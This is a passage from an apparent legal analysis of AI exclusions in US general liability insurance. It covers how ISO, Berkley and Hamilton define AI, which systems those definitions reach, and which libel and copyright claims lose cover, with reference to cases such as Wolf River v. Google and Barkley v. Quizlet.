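The insurer may be able to recover some of the defence costs later. California's Supreme Court held in *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997) that an insurer can reclaim money it spent solely on claims the policy could not have covered, though other states do not allow this. The insurer could not use the reimbursement endorsement on Kirkland's policy here, because it applies only if the policy covered none of the claims.

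The answer changes if the member was hurt only once and blames both the chatbot's plan and a trainer who watched her follow it without stepping in. A court that applies a "but for" test would probably find that the whole injury arose out of the plan, much as the Georgia court treated the bar's poor security. The insurer would then owe the gym neither cover nor a defence, despite the claim against the trainer.

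Some courts would look more closely at whether the two causes were independent. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol so it fired too easily. He took it hunting in his car, and when he drove over a bump, it went off and hit a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injury arising out of the use of a motor vehicle. California's Supreme Court still held that the policy covered the claim, because filing the trigger was negligence independent of his driving.

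The gym could rely on this decision if a badly maintained cable had snapped while the member was following the chatbot's plan. It could not easily rely on the decision for the trainer, whose only mistake was letting the member follow the plan.

Courts begin with the complaint, so its wording also matters. A complaint that accuses the gym of giving a member a dangerous plan, without mentioning a chatbot, gives the insurer little reason to refuse a defence at the outset. Lawyers who hope to collect from the insurer therefore have an incentive to leave the AI out. But in some states the insurer can use facts from outside the complaint, and it can usually defend the lawsuit while reserving the right to deny payment once the facts emerge.

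Conversely, a complaint may wrongly blame AI. Berkley's exclusion applies to "alleged" use, so a mistaken allegation may be enough to trigger it. ISO's AI forms do not contain that word, although its assault exclusion does. Under the ISO AI forms, the gym could therefore argue that the exclusion never applied because a trainer wrote the plan, at least in states that let it use such evidence.

A clause like the one Dubose and Van Houten quote would put the gym in a worse position. The insurer could call the whole lawsuit a single "claim", say that it involves generative AI, and refuse to pay even for the part about the mat. The gym would answer that the broken wrist is a separate claim. The gym's reading seems better, but it might have to sue its insurer to establish it, while also paying lawyers to defend the original lawsuit.

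### Could an exclusion be too broad to enforce?

Policyholders' lawyers also argue, more ambitiously, that a very broad AI exclusion makes the policy's cover illusory. Courts have often refused to read an exclusion so widely that it would "swallow" the cover the customer paid for. Policyholder Pulse argues that businesses now use AI in marketing, customer service, logistics and hiring, so an insurer could soon connect almost any claim to it.

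Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, replaces "Artificial Intelligence" in Berkley's wording with "a computer or computers". Harrington suggests that nobody would buy such a policy, because people now do nearly everything with computers.

Insurers have a practical reply and a legal one. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's endorsements, made the practical one when he argued that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk "might just walk away" from it (Insurance Journal, 2026). On this view, a bakery with an AI exclusion is better off than one that cannot find an insurer. That may be true, but it only supports having exclusions in general and does not show that any particular exclusion is fair or clear.

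Insurers have a stronger legal reply, because many courts call cover illusory only if the policy would pay nothing in any circumstances the customer could reasonably expect. A general liability policy with CG 40 47 still covers many claims unrelated to AI, such as one from a delivery driver who trips on the bakery's broken step. Insurers can also point out that ordinary policies already exclude cover that is central to some businesses. The standard form excludes most Coverage B offences for firms whose business is advertising, broadcasting or publishing, and the Kirkland policy excludes all professional services.

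The argument is therefore weak for most businesses with an ISO form. It is stronger for a company that sells a generative AI product, since CG 40 47 could leave it with little cover beyond accidents on its own premises. Policyholder Pulse likewise says the argument may be "particularly compelling" for technology companies. But such a company would have to explain why it bought a policy with an exclusion that named its product, and an insurer would say the company knew exactly what it was giving up.

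Harrington's comparison works best against an absolute exclusion like Berkley's, which applies to far more software than ISO's does. Even under that exclusion, directors might have cover for a claim about an ordinary merger or a bribe if AI played no part in it.

If a court accepts the argument, it may well keep the exclusion but read it more narrowly. It might require, for example, that the injury come from something the AI produced, so that the exclusion would apply to a chatbot's bad advice but not to a chatbot's staff rota. That would help policyholders a good deal, and it is a much smaller step for a judge than striking out the exclusion. The argument will also get stronger if AI becomes part of nearly all office work, because the broad reading would then remove more cover each year without any change in the wording.

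State regulators rejected some of the filings as overbroad, but a court can still read an approved exclusion narrowly.

### Has a court ruled on an AI exclusion?

No US court appears to have ruled on these exclusions yet. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that there had been no bellwether case to show how courts would interpret them. Dubose and Van Houten call the exclusions "new and untested". *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by SDV, a law firm that represents policyholders, lists the breadth of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts will probably face. In December 2026 Lyons still described the coverage fights as "coming".

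The delay is unsurprising for general liability, because insurers could not attach ISO's forms until January 2026. Even then, a policyholder has nothing to take to court until someone is injured during the policy period and sues, and the insurer refuses the claim. McMullin expects the first disputes to involve directors and officers or errors and omissions policies. These usually cover claims made during the policy period, even if the conduct happened earlier, so a new exclusion can affect a lawsuit almost at once. A ruling on Berkley's long list of examples would be only a rough guide to how courts will read ISO's single sentence.

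Courts may also decide some technology cases without reaching an exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports a Delaware ruling on thousands of lawsuits that accuse Facebook and Instagram of harming children. Judge Sheldon Rennie held that Meta's general liability insurers did not have to defend the company because the lawsuits described deliberate acts rather than accidents. The claims fell outside the policies' grant of coverage, so an AI exclusion would not have changed the result.

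The law firm Barnes & Thornburg criticizes that ruling as narrow. It says most courts accept that a deliberate act can lead to an accident if nobody expected or intended the result, and it sees no clear reason to treat software design differently from the design of any other product. If other courts follow the Delaware judge, chatbot developers could lose coverage for design claims even under policies that never mention AI, and the wording of the exclusions would matter less.

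The new exclusions may also affect disputes over older policies. Policyholder Pulse argues that if insurers needed an AI exclusion in 2026, their policies from 2022 or 2023 probably covered AI claims. It notes that courts sometimes treat an added exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the risk. Insurers can reply that they were only clarifying what they had always meant.

PropertyCasualty360's analysis of the ISO forms supports both sides. It describes the endorsements as a way to "clarify" that general liability policies were never meant to cover this exposure, but also states that attaching one will "generally result in a reduction of coverage", which would not be true if the policy had never covered the exposure.

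## Which systems count as AI under each definition?

ISO's definition of generative AI clearly includes image generators, as well as chatbots and agents that run on language models. It probably excludes most software that only scores, sorts or steers, although an insurer could argue that the word "responses" in the definition includes such software. W. R. Berkley's definition of AI is much wider and may include even simple statistical formulas. Published reports do not quote a definition from any Berkshire Hathaway or Travelers filing. ISO's is the best guide to theirs, because most definitions in the early 2026 filings matched it.

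### What ISO's definition requires

ISO defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that has "the ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the definition is not limited to them.

The words "learning" and "trained on data" leave out software that only follows rules a programmer wrote. Suppose a garden centre's chatbot picks from stored answers, one of which wrongly tells customers that they can handle a weedkiller without gloves. If a customer burns her hands as a result, the exclusion does not apply, because an employee wrote the answer. It probably would apply if a language model had composed it.

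The system must also be able to create content or responses, whether or not it did so in the case at hand. For example, a hotel might use a language model only to sort guests' emails into "urgent" and "routine". The model labels a warning about a loose balcony railing "routine", and a guest falls. The model produced only a one-word label for the hotel, but it counts as generative AI because it can write other text. An older email filter that can only sort would probably not count, even if it made the same mistake.

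A business may have trouble working out whether its software meets the definition, because two products can do the same job and look identical on screen, and only the vendor may know which one runs on a language model.

### The trouble with "responses"

In a loose sense, every trained system responds to its input. A factory camera, for example, takes a picture of a part and outputs "pass" or "fail". If that output counts as a response, ISO's definition includes almost all machine learning, and the word "generative" does not narrow it.

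An insurer could defend this reading by pointing to the word "or". Courts try to give every word in a contract some effect, so "responses" should mean something that "content" does not already include.

The policyholder has a good argument that a "response" is a reply to a question or prompt, like a chatbot's. ISO may have added the word to stop anyone claiming that a chatbot's passing remark is not "content". The rest of the definition supports this reading. All five of ISO's examples are things a person might write, draw or record. The system also has to "create" its response, whereas the camera selects one of two labels that somebody else wrote.

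The narrow reading seems better, but the policyholder may not need to show that it is. When wording is ambiguous, most courts adopt any reasonable reading that preserves coverage.

### Where ISO's wording came from

Big “I” says Verisk based the definition on "existing definitions provided by government sources and NAIC definitions", but the published texts only partly support this.

The NAIC's definitions are in a model bulletin on insurers' own use of AI, adopted in December 2023 (NAIC, 2023). The bulletin describes an AI system as "machine-based", machine learning as computers learning from data, and generative AI as AI that produces content "similar to, but not a direct copy of", existing content. ISO's sentence reads like a blend of these three definitions.

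President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content".

ISO's definition is wider than the two government definitions. It adds the word "responses", depends on a system's "ability" rather than on what the system does, and drops the idea that the output resembles existing material. Each change widens the definition relative to these two, though Verisk may have used other government sources.

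The bulletin could help a policyholder in a dispute over the word "responses", because it defines a "predictive model" separately from generative AI, as one that finds patterns in historic data to predict outcomes. If Verisk borrowed from definitions that separate prediction from generation, it probably did not mean to merge the two.

This argument might be somewhat stronger in Connecticut, one of the three states that reportedly approved the most requests. Its insurance department adopted the bulletin in February 2024, according to the NAIC (2026). But the bulletin governs insurers' conduct, not the meaning of their policies, so a court could well ignore it.

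### Why ISO excluded only generative AI

According to Big "I", Verisk says ISO acted because generative AI risks were developing quickly and insurers asked for a tool to deal with them. That doesn't explain why ISO didn't also exclude older kinds of AI. One plausible reason is that insurers have covered accidents involving predictive software for years and have some idea of what they cost.

Big "I" distinguishes "regular AI", which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. If Verisk intended the same distinction, the camera and the older email filter fall outside the definition.

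ISO's forms are limited to generative AI, but the absolute exclusions now on the market are not. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* makes this distinction, though it calls ISO's definition broad. Policyholder Pulse overlooks the limit when it says that one of ISO's endorsements appears designed to eliminate coverage for "nearly any claim with a connection to AI".

### Berkley's definition

Berkley's form defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, an April 2026 note by the law firm Jones Day, reprints the full definition.

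This part of the definition matches, word for word, a definition written for policymakers by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Berkley then added a clause about systems that generate synthetic content, and its wording closely follows Executive Order 14110. President Trump had revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (MG+M, *Revocation of Executive Order 14110*, 2025), but the revocation does not affect a private contract that uses the same words.

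A definition of this kind has to be broad to be useful to a regulator, who can then decide which systems need rules. An exclusion that uses an equally broad definition removes coverage for everything within it at once.

The word "infers" in Berkley's definition is hard to interpret. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same sentence, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is the most detailed official reading of it. The guidelines are not binding even in Europe, and a US court could disregard them, but they are useful evidence of how broadly the words can be read.

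The European Commission counts spam filters, fraud detection and image classifiers as AI. It also counts early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules doctors supplied instead of learning from data. ISO's definition excludes these expert systems.

Spreadsheet formulas, database queries and chess programs that use classical search methods do not count as AI under the guidelines, according to *What is an AI system?*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

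Berkley's definition could cover more systems than the European one. The Commission relies heavily on recital 12 of the AI Act, an introductory passage that separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems". Berkley's definition has no such passage. It also omits the Act's requirement that the system be designed to operate with some autonomy, although the Commission requires only a little. A US court might impose a similar limit by reading the exclusion narrowly, but it would need a basis outside the definition.

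The Hunton lawyers who reprinted the form in National Law Review doubt that anyone except "the most sophisticated AI engineers" could understand the definition. Few of the brokers who sell these policies, the risk managers who buy them or the judges who interpret them know what happens inside a model. The lawyers suggest that an insurer may simply deny any claim that mentions AI. That would be a mistake, because alleging that software is "AI" does not establish whether it infers.

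### Hamilton's definition and the filings that name agents

Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion, like ISO's, applies only to generative AI. According to Policyholder Pulse, the definition includes systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts, and names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples.

Naming products makes the easy cases clear, but the names go out of date quickly, as Bard's did when Google renamed it. This matters little for Hamilton's list, which is also open-ended.

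The reference to user prompts is more important. It makes Hamilton's definition narrower than ISO's in one respect, because it leaves out systems that work without user prompts, such as a camera on a production line. An AI agent that starts work by itself every night is a less clear case, because the insurer would say that its initial instructions were a prompt.

Some of the insurers' own definitions mention large language models, image generators and autonomous agents, according to Insuraviews. Big “I” compares an autonomous agent to a digital employee with broad access to a company's systems, and says a standard chatbot may not qualify as one.

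An agent that runs on a language model already meets ISO's definition because the model can write text and code. Naming agents mainly prevents policyholders from arguing that deleting a file or ordering a part is not "content". It might also widen the exclusion by accident. If the policy does not define an autonomous agent, an insurer could apply the phrase to a warehouse robot that plans its own route but generates no text. The presenters did not rule out that regulators will demand more specific language.

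### Eight systems under three definitions

The table shows whether a system meets each definition, not whether a policy would otherwise cover a claim about that system. Berkley's form amends policies other than general liability, so its column shows which systems the definition would include if an insurer used it for general liability.

| System | ISO | Berkley | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot that runs on a language model | Yes: it writes replies | Yes: it generates content | Yes: it writes text when prompted |
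| Image generator | Yes: it creates images | Yes: it generates content | Yes: the definition names two |
| Agent that acts in other software | Yes, if it runs on a language model | Yes: it makes decisions | Probably: it writes text, but may act without a fresh prompt |
| Résumé ranker | **Doubtful**: yes if it runs on a language model, otherwise probably not | Yes: it makes recommendations | **Doubtful**, for the same reason as under ISO |
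| Credit-scoring model | Probably not: it produces a number | **Doubtful** if it is a simple formula, otherwise yes | Probably not: a score is not text or imagery |
| Factory inspection camera | Probably not: it selects "pass" or "fail" | Yes: it decides which parts to ship | Probably not: it has no user prompts |
| Driverless car | **Doubtful**: steering is not content, but the software may include a generative model | Yes: its decisions move a vehicle | Probably not: it drives without prompts |
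| Spell-checker | No if it uses a word list; yes if it rewrites sentences with a language model | **Doubtful** if it uses a word list, otherwise yes | No if it uses a word list; probably yes if it rewrites sentences on request |

The résumé ranker is the clearest example of a product whose status depends on how it was built. One ranker might be a model trained on past hiring decisions that can output only a score from 0 to 100. Another might send each résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask for a score. Employers would see the same ranked list, but only the second ranker can clearly create content.

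Lyons illustrates insurers' worry about AI with a miscalibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. ISO's form probably would not exclude those claims if the system can only pass or reject parts. But some inspection systems generate an image of a flawless part and compare the real part with it. Such a system arguably meets the form's definition because it can create images, even though no person ever looks at them.

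Credit scoring is a borderline case under Berkley's definition. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that predates modern AI and gives each fact about the borrower, such as missed payments, a fixed weight. The European Commission's definition excludes systems that use this method to improve mathematical optimization. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that logistic regression is AI when an organization uses it to make decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for public benefits. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, another law firm's summary, gives credit approvals as an example of decisions that AI automates.

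If European specialists disagree about whether a formula from the last century "infers", a US policyholder can reasonably argue that the word is ambiguous. That argument would not help a policyholder whose newer scoring model uses a neural network.

The European Commission treats older language software that uses encoded grammar rules as AI, so a grammar checker from the 1990s might meet Berkley's definition. A spell-checker that only looks words up in a list is less likely to meet it, because it works more like a database query.

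It is hard to decide what counts as the "system" in a driverless car. Suppose a car's driving software only detects obstacles and steers, but its dashboard has a voice assistant that runs on a language model. An insurer could treat the whole car as one system and say that it has the ability to create speech. A court would more likely treat the assistant and the driving software as separate systems, since they run on different models. If the driving software used a language model to describe the road before choosing a manoeuvre, the insurer's case would be much stronger.

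### Ordinary software with a generative feature

Most businesses will have the same problem with their office software. A word processor might have a button that drafts a letter, and an accounting program might answer questions about unpaid invoices. If the whole program counts as generative AI because one feature does, a letter someone typed by hand could count as the product of a generative AI system.

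Under ISO's wording, policyholders have a good argument that a word processor with a generative AI feature is not itself generative AI. The definition applies to a "learning system or model" "trained on data", which describes the model the vendor trained for that feature but not the program around it. Even if a court disagreed, the insurer would still have to link the injury to AI, which would be very hard if the typist never used the feature.

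It is harder to tell whether the exclusion applies when an AI feature runs without being asked. For example, a plumber might search the web for a valve's pressure limit and follow the AI-written summary above the results. If the summary is wrong, the valve could burst and bring down a neighbour's ceiling. The plumber did not set out to use AI and may not have noticed doing so, but the summary came from a system that meets ISO's definition. Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use may trigger the exclusion.

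Vendors can also add such features in the middle of a policy year. If a firm described its AI use accurately when it bought the policy in January, a software update could make that description out of date by June.

For building contractors, coverage can depend heavily on the type of software they use. ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, surveyed more than 1,000 industry leaders and found that cost estimating was the most common use of AI, at 24%, followed by bid management at 22%. Rosanes, who reports the survey, quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, who says the exclusion could apply when a contractor uses AI for just "one estimate, takeoff or design decision".

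A takeoff is a list of the materials a job needs, which the contractor works out from the drawings. Suppose a takeoff tool counts too few brackets for a deck, the crew installs only that many and the deck collapses. Levin's warning is right if the tool uses a language model to read the drawings. If it uses image recognition that can only find and count symbols, ISO's exclusion probably does not apply. Contractors will need to ask the vendor which kind of tool they have.

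### What courts do when the definition is unclear

Jones Day explains that a court starts with the policy's own definition, if there is one, and reads the words as an ordinary person would. This matters for technical terms, because an engineer might call a camera's "fail" signal a response, but few shop owners would say that the camera had created one. Expert evidence would still be important for the separate question of how the software works.

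To establish that a definition is ambiguous, the policyholder has to show that its words have at least two reasonable meanings and that one of them preserves coverage. "Responses" and "infers" both look like good candidates for that argument. The Hunton lawyers' complaint that only engineers can understand Berkley's definition would not by itself persuade most judges, who expect to work through difficult contracts. Some courts are less willing to resolve ambiguity in favor of large companies that negotiated the wording themselves, but few buyers negotiate a standard ISO form.

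If the policy doesn't define the term, its ordinary meaning applies, and the result depends on which term the insurer used. To most people "generative AI" probably means chatbots and image generators, so a policyholder with a credit-scoring model might be better off without a definition. "Artificial intelligence" is riskier for the policyholder, because people use it for almost anything clever that a computer does. Vendors also advertise ordinary products as "AI-powered", and an insurer could quote that advertising as evidence of the term's ordinary meaning.

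Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate clear definitions of "AI", "generative AI" and "use" before they renew, and to ask for an exception for incidental use. It would also be useful to change ISO's form by replacing the reference to a system's "ability" with a requirement that the injury come from content the system actually created. The hotel that used a language model only to sort its email would then have a strong argument that it was still covered for the guest's fall from the balcony. The plumber who relied on the mistaken summary would still lose cover, unless the policy also made an exception for incidental use.

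## Which copyright, defamation and other content claims lose cover?

ISO's generative AI exclusions remove cover for libel, invasion of privacy, and copying in a firm's own advertisements when the claim arises out of generative AI. Ordinary businesses that publish AI-written material lose the most cover, while AI developers lose much less because a standard general liability policy would not have covered the best-known lawsuits against them, such as those over training data.

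### How much intellectual property cover existed before

The standard form excludes claims arising out of the infringement of copyright, patents, trademarks, trade secrets or other intellectual property rights. An exception restores cover for infringement of copyright, trade dress or slogans, but only in the insured's own advertisement. For example, the insurer has to defend a café and pay if the café puts a photographer's picture on a billboard without permission, but owes nothing if the café sells mugs printed with the same picture.

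The advertisement must also be about the insured's own goods or services. The carve-back does not apply to an agency that designs the billboard for the café, because the billboard is not the agency's own advertisement.

The Travelers form has a similar exclusion with a slightly different carve-back, which leaves out trade dress.

| Claim | Standard form | Travelers form |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing a patent, trademark or trade secret | Excluded | Excluded |
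| Infringing copyright in a product, manual or internal document | Excluded | Excluded |
| Infringing copyright in the insured's advertisement | Covered | Covered |
| Infringing a slogan in the insured's advertisement | Covered | Covered |
| Infringing trade dress in the insured's advertisement | Covered | Excluded |

An AI exclusion can remove cover only where the table says "Covered", and press accounts often miss this. Big “I” says insurers are using Coverage B exclusions to address "intellectual property infringements", without mentioning that the policy already excluded most of them. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes Coverage B as responding to claims such as "defamation, copyright infringement or trademark violations". This is wrong about trademarks and right about copyright only for advertisements. If a toy maker's AI-designed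 logo infringes a rival's trademark, CG 40 48 removes no cover, because the toy maker had none for that claim in 2025 either.

Coverage for slogans is less clear because a company can register a slogan as a trademark. The policyholder would then argue that the carve-back for slogans still applies. Some insurers' forms rule out that argument by covering a slogan only if it is not also a trademark.

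Both forms also remove most of Coverage B from media and internet businesses, leaving them cover only for false arrest, malicious prosecution and wrongful eviction. This exclusion applies to firms whose business is advertising, broadcasting or publishing, firms that design or choose the content of other people's websites, and internet search, access, content and service providers.

Having a website does not make a bakery an internet business. Under the Travelers form, producing newsletters about one's own goods also does not count as publishing, and placing advertisements online does not by itself count as being in the advertising business.

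### What an ordinary business loses

ISO's CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 have the same effect on Coverage B, so a firm worried only about libel and copying claims gains nothing from the narrower form.

Libel cover is probably the most important loss. Suppose a restaurant uses a language model to write its newsletter. The model mixes up two suppliers, and the newsletter wrongly states that a former supplier sold the restaurant spoiled meat. Without an AI exclusion, the restaurant's insurer would have to defend the supplier's lawsuit and pay any damages up to the policy limit. With either endorsement, the insurer would owe nothing if it could show that the error came from the model.

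Coverage B is well suited to this kind of mistake. The policy excludes statements the insured knew were false when it published them, and insurers often raise that exclusion when one business disparages another. It does not apply here because nobody at the restaurant knew the model's output was false. The AI exclusion therefore removes cover for careless but honest mistakes, which are the claims a policyholder would most expect its insurer to pay.

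Many small firms run this risk because they use AI to write and edit communications. MoneyGeek cites a June 2026 survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 90% of small-business AI users said they did so.

The exclusions also remove Coverage B offences that have little to do with publishing, such as false arrest. If a shop's language model names the wrong customer as a thief when summarizing security reports, and a guard detains that customer, the false arrest claim would probably arise out of generative AI.

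Some claims about AI-written content were never covered. Both forms exclude claims over a wrong price in an advertisement or goods that are not as advertised. If a clothing shop's AI-written advertisement calls a leaky jacket waterproof, the shop has to pay for any resulting customer claims itself, with or without an AI exclusion.

Insurers might resist some chatbot claims even if the policy has no AI exclusion. The Travelers form, like the standard one, excludes injury arising out of an "electronic chatroom or bulletin board" that the insured hosts, owns or controls. An insurer could argue that a customer-service chatbot is a chatroom, but the argument is weak because the term normally means a place where people talk to one another.

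### A marketing firm and a rival's slogan

MoneyGeek illustrates the exclusions with the example of a five-person marketing shop that uses an AI tool to draft advertising copy for a client. A competitor sues, claiming the copy infringes its trademarked slogan, and the shop's insurer denies coverage because of a generative AI exclusion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the defence costs $90,000 and the case settles for $60,000. The shop would probably have had to pay this $150,000 even without the AI exclusion. Advertising is the shop's business, so the media exclusion already applied. The copy also promoted the client's goods, so the infringement was not in the shop's own advertisement.

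Placing advertisements for others online does not by itself count as the business of advertising, but this shop also writes the advertisements, so that point may not help it.

A marketing firm that mainly organizes trade fairs might have had cover, because it could argue that its business is not advertising. A firm that used the slogan to promote its own services might also have had cover, because the advertisement was its own. The client, such as a mattress retailer, had cover because the advertisement was about its own products, even though somebody else wrote the words.

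| Who is the defendant? | Insurer pays without an AI exclusion | Insurer pays with CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The marketing shop, over copy for its client | Probably $0 | $0 |
| A firm that mainly organizes trade fairs, over an advertisement for its own services | $150,000 | $0 |
| The mattress retailer, over the advertisement for its mattresses | $150,000 | $0 |

The retailer is therefore worse off than the shop that used the AI, and it may not have known about that use. The retailer's contract may require the shop to reimburse it, but the shop's general liability policy would not cover the reimbursement, because Coverage B generally excludes liability that exists only because the insured agreed to it in a contract.

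The result could also depend on where the slogan came from. If the tool produced it unprompted, the claim clearly arises out of generative AI. If a copywriter typed the slogan into the prompt and asked for a paragraph around it, the trade-fair firm could argue that the infringement would have happened without the AI. But if the copywriter knew that the slogan belonged to a rival, the insurer could rely on a different exclusion, for knowingly violating another's rights.

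Under the Travelers form, the competitor's choice of claims matters too. Suppose the competitor sues the retailer for trademark infringement and also for disparagement, because a salesman's email called its mattresses a fire hazard. Under the standard form, the insurer has to defend the disparagement claim. The Travelers exclusion removes cover for that claim, because it applies to every Coverage B claim in a lawsuit that alleges trademark infringement.

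The Travelers form has an exception that restores cover for the other claims if the lawsuit also alleges that the retailer's advertisement infringed a copyright, title or slogan. Adding ISO's AI exclusion to that policy would remove cover for the slogan claim if AI wrote the slogan. On the wording, the disparagement claim would stay covered, because the exception depends only on what the lawsuit alleges.

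### Lawsuits over training data

The largest known payment in an AI copyright case is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of using pirated copies of their books. A standard general liability policy would not have paid for the settlement or the legal defence, even without an AI exclusion, because the alleged copying took place while Anthropic was assembling books to train its models, not in an advertisement.

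More of these lawsuits have followed. In March 2026 the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books, which had opted out of the settlement, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Cengage and Hachette asked to join a class action that writers and illustrators brought against Google in 2023, according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026).

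Major publishers and the novelist Scott Turow have also sued Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, alleging that Meta trained its Llama models on pirated works and removed the copyright notices to hide where the works came from (Batliner, 2026, *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*). Removing a copyright notice is not on the Coverage B list, and the intellectual property exclusion would probably apply anyway.

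An AI developer could still lose a little cover. If it ran an advertisement featuring a poem its model had written, and the poem copied a living poet's work, the infringement would be in the developer's own advertisement. Unless the developer counted as a media or internet business, it would have had cover for that claim, which CG 40 48 would remove. But the amount would be tiny compared with a training-data settlement.

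### Barkley v. Quizlet

Big “I” cites one lawsuit as an example of what the new Coverage B exclusions address. Barkley & Associates, which publishes exam guides for nurse practitioners, sued the online study service Quizlet in July 2024 for copyright and trademark infringement. Barkley alleged, among other things, that Quizlet had trained its AI on Barkley's materials, according to *Quizlet’s Copyright Fight* (2025), a note by the law firm Thompson Coburn on an earlier ruling that let the case proceed.

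Quizlet has since won *Barkley and Associates, Inc. v. Quizlet, Inc* (2026) without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted it summary judgment on July 14. The evidence showed that Quizlet used OpenAI's and Google's language models rather than building its own. Both sides agreed that students, not Quizlet, had uploaded Barkley's content.

A company directly infringes copyright only if it causes the copying. Barkley had screenshots of Quizlet's chat feature reproducing Barkley's material, but the user had asked for new questions "based on this barkley flashcard set". The court held that the user had caused any copying by choosing the material and telling the tool what to do with it. It also found that Quizlet, having removed 3,881 study sets after complaints, qualified for a legal safe harbour for online services. It rejected the trademark claims because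 Barkley's name appeared only in what users had uploaded.

The standard policy would not have covered this lawsuit. The alleged copying was in flashcards and study guides rather than advertisements, and the policy excludes trademark claims. Quizlet also looks like an internet content or service provider, which would exclude it from most of Coverage B.

Quizlet's best argument for a defence would have been Barkley's complaint that Quizlet put the Barkley name in web addresses to attract people using search engines, because that sounds like advertising. But both forms exclude the unauthorized use of another's name in a domain name or metatag (a hidden label that search engines read), or in similar tactics to mislead another's customers.

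Although the case is a poor example of cover that an AI exclusion removes, it shows why the duty to defend matters, because Quizlet needed two years of litigation to win. A café whose policy has CG 40 48 has to pay its own lawyers if it faces an equally weak claim over text that a language model wrote for its billboard.

The court's reasoning may also hurt small businesses that use AI. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* calls user-directed AI "a shield" for Quizlet. If a court blames the user rather than the company that runs the tool, the blame would fall on the café that asked for the billboard text. The comparison is not exact, because Quizlet's users supplied the copied material themselves, while a café owner who types "write me something catchy" supplies none. A court might therefore be slower to blame the café's owner, but the café published the text and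 is the obvious defendant.

### Wolf River and the other libel suits against Google

The Decoder reports that insurers cite two cases as evidence of the AI risk they face. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google, and Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. A standard general liability policy would not have covered either case. The media exclusion names internet search providers, which include Google, and the Air Canada customer's financial loss matches no Coverage B offence.

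Wolf River's claim is still serious. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Some customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. In its complaint, Wolf River blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and alleges that none of the sources they cited supported the statement.

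The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit against Google as much stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

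In the latest reported ruling, from January 2026, a judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court and sent it back to Minnesota state court.

Two more libel suits against Google have survived its attempts to dismiss them. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court ruled on July 24 that the activist Robby Starbuck could sue over statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Starbuck accuses Bard of spreading false accusations of sexual assault, and quotes the judge as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law".

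James Keene, a former FBI operative, filed a similar suit, and in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of it go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges in an amended complaint filed in October that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

These suits matter to businesses unlike Google because an ordinary company's chatbot could make the same error. Suppose a rival solar installer's sales chatbot tells homeowners that the attorney general is suing Wolf River. Because the installer is not an internet business, its standard policy would pay for its defence and, with a $1 million limit like Kirkland's, up to $1 million in damages. With CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 added, the policy would pay nothing. Insurers who cite Wolf River's lawsuit may well have this kind of claim in mind, or they may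 be thinking of other types of policy.

Keene's complaint alleges that Google kept publishing the false statements long after he told it they were wrong. If Wolf River sends such an installer proof that there is no lawsuit, and the installer leaves the chatbot running unchanged, the insurer could refuse to cover later statements on the ground that the installer knew they were false, even without an AI exclusion. A letter that merely denied there was a lawsuit would give the insurer a weaker case, since recipients often don't believe such letters.

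Suppose the installer's policy gained an AI exclusion at its January 2026 renewal, but the chatbot first made the claim in November 2025. The 2025 policy still covers what the chatbot published that year, no matter when Wolf River sues. The 2026 policy would exclude the chatbot's later repetitions even without the AI exclusion, because both forms exclude material that the insured first published before the policy began. The installer might argue that each reply is new material because the chatbot writes it from scratch. Courts would probably care more about whether the replies made the same accusation than whether they used the same words.

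### Privacy claims

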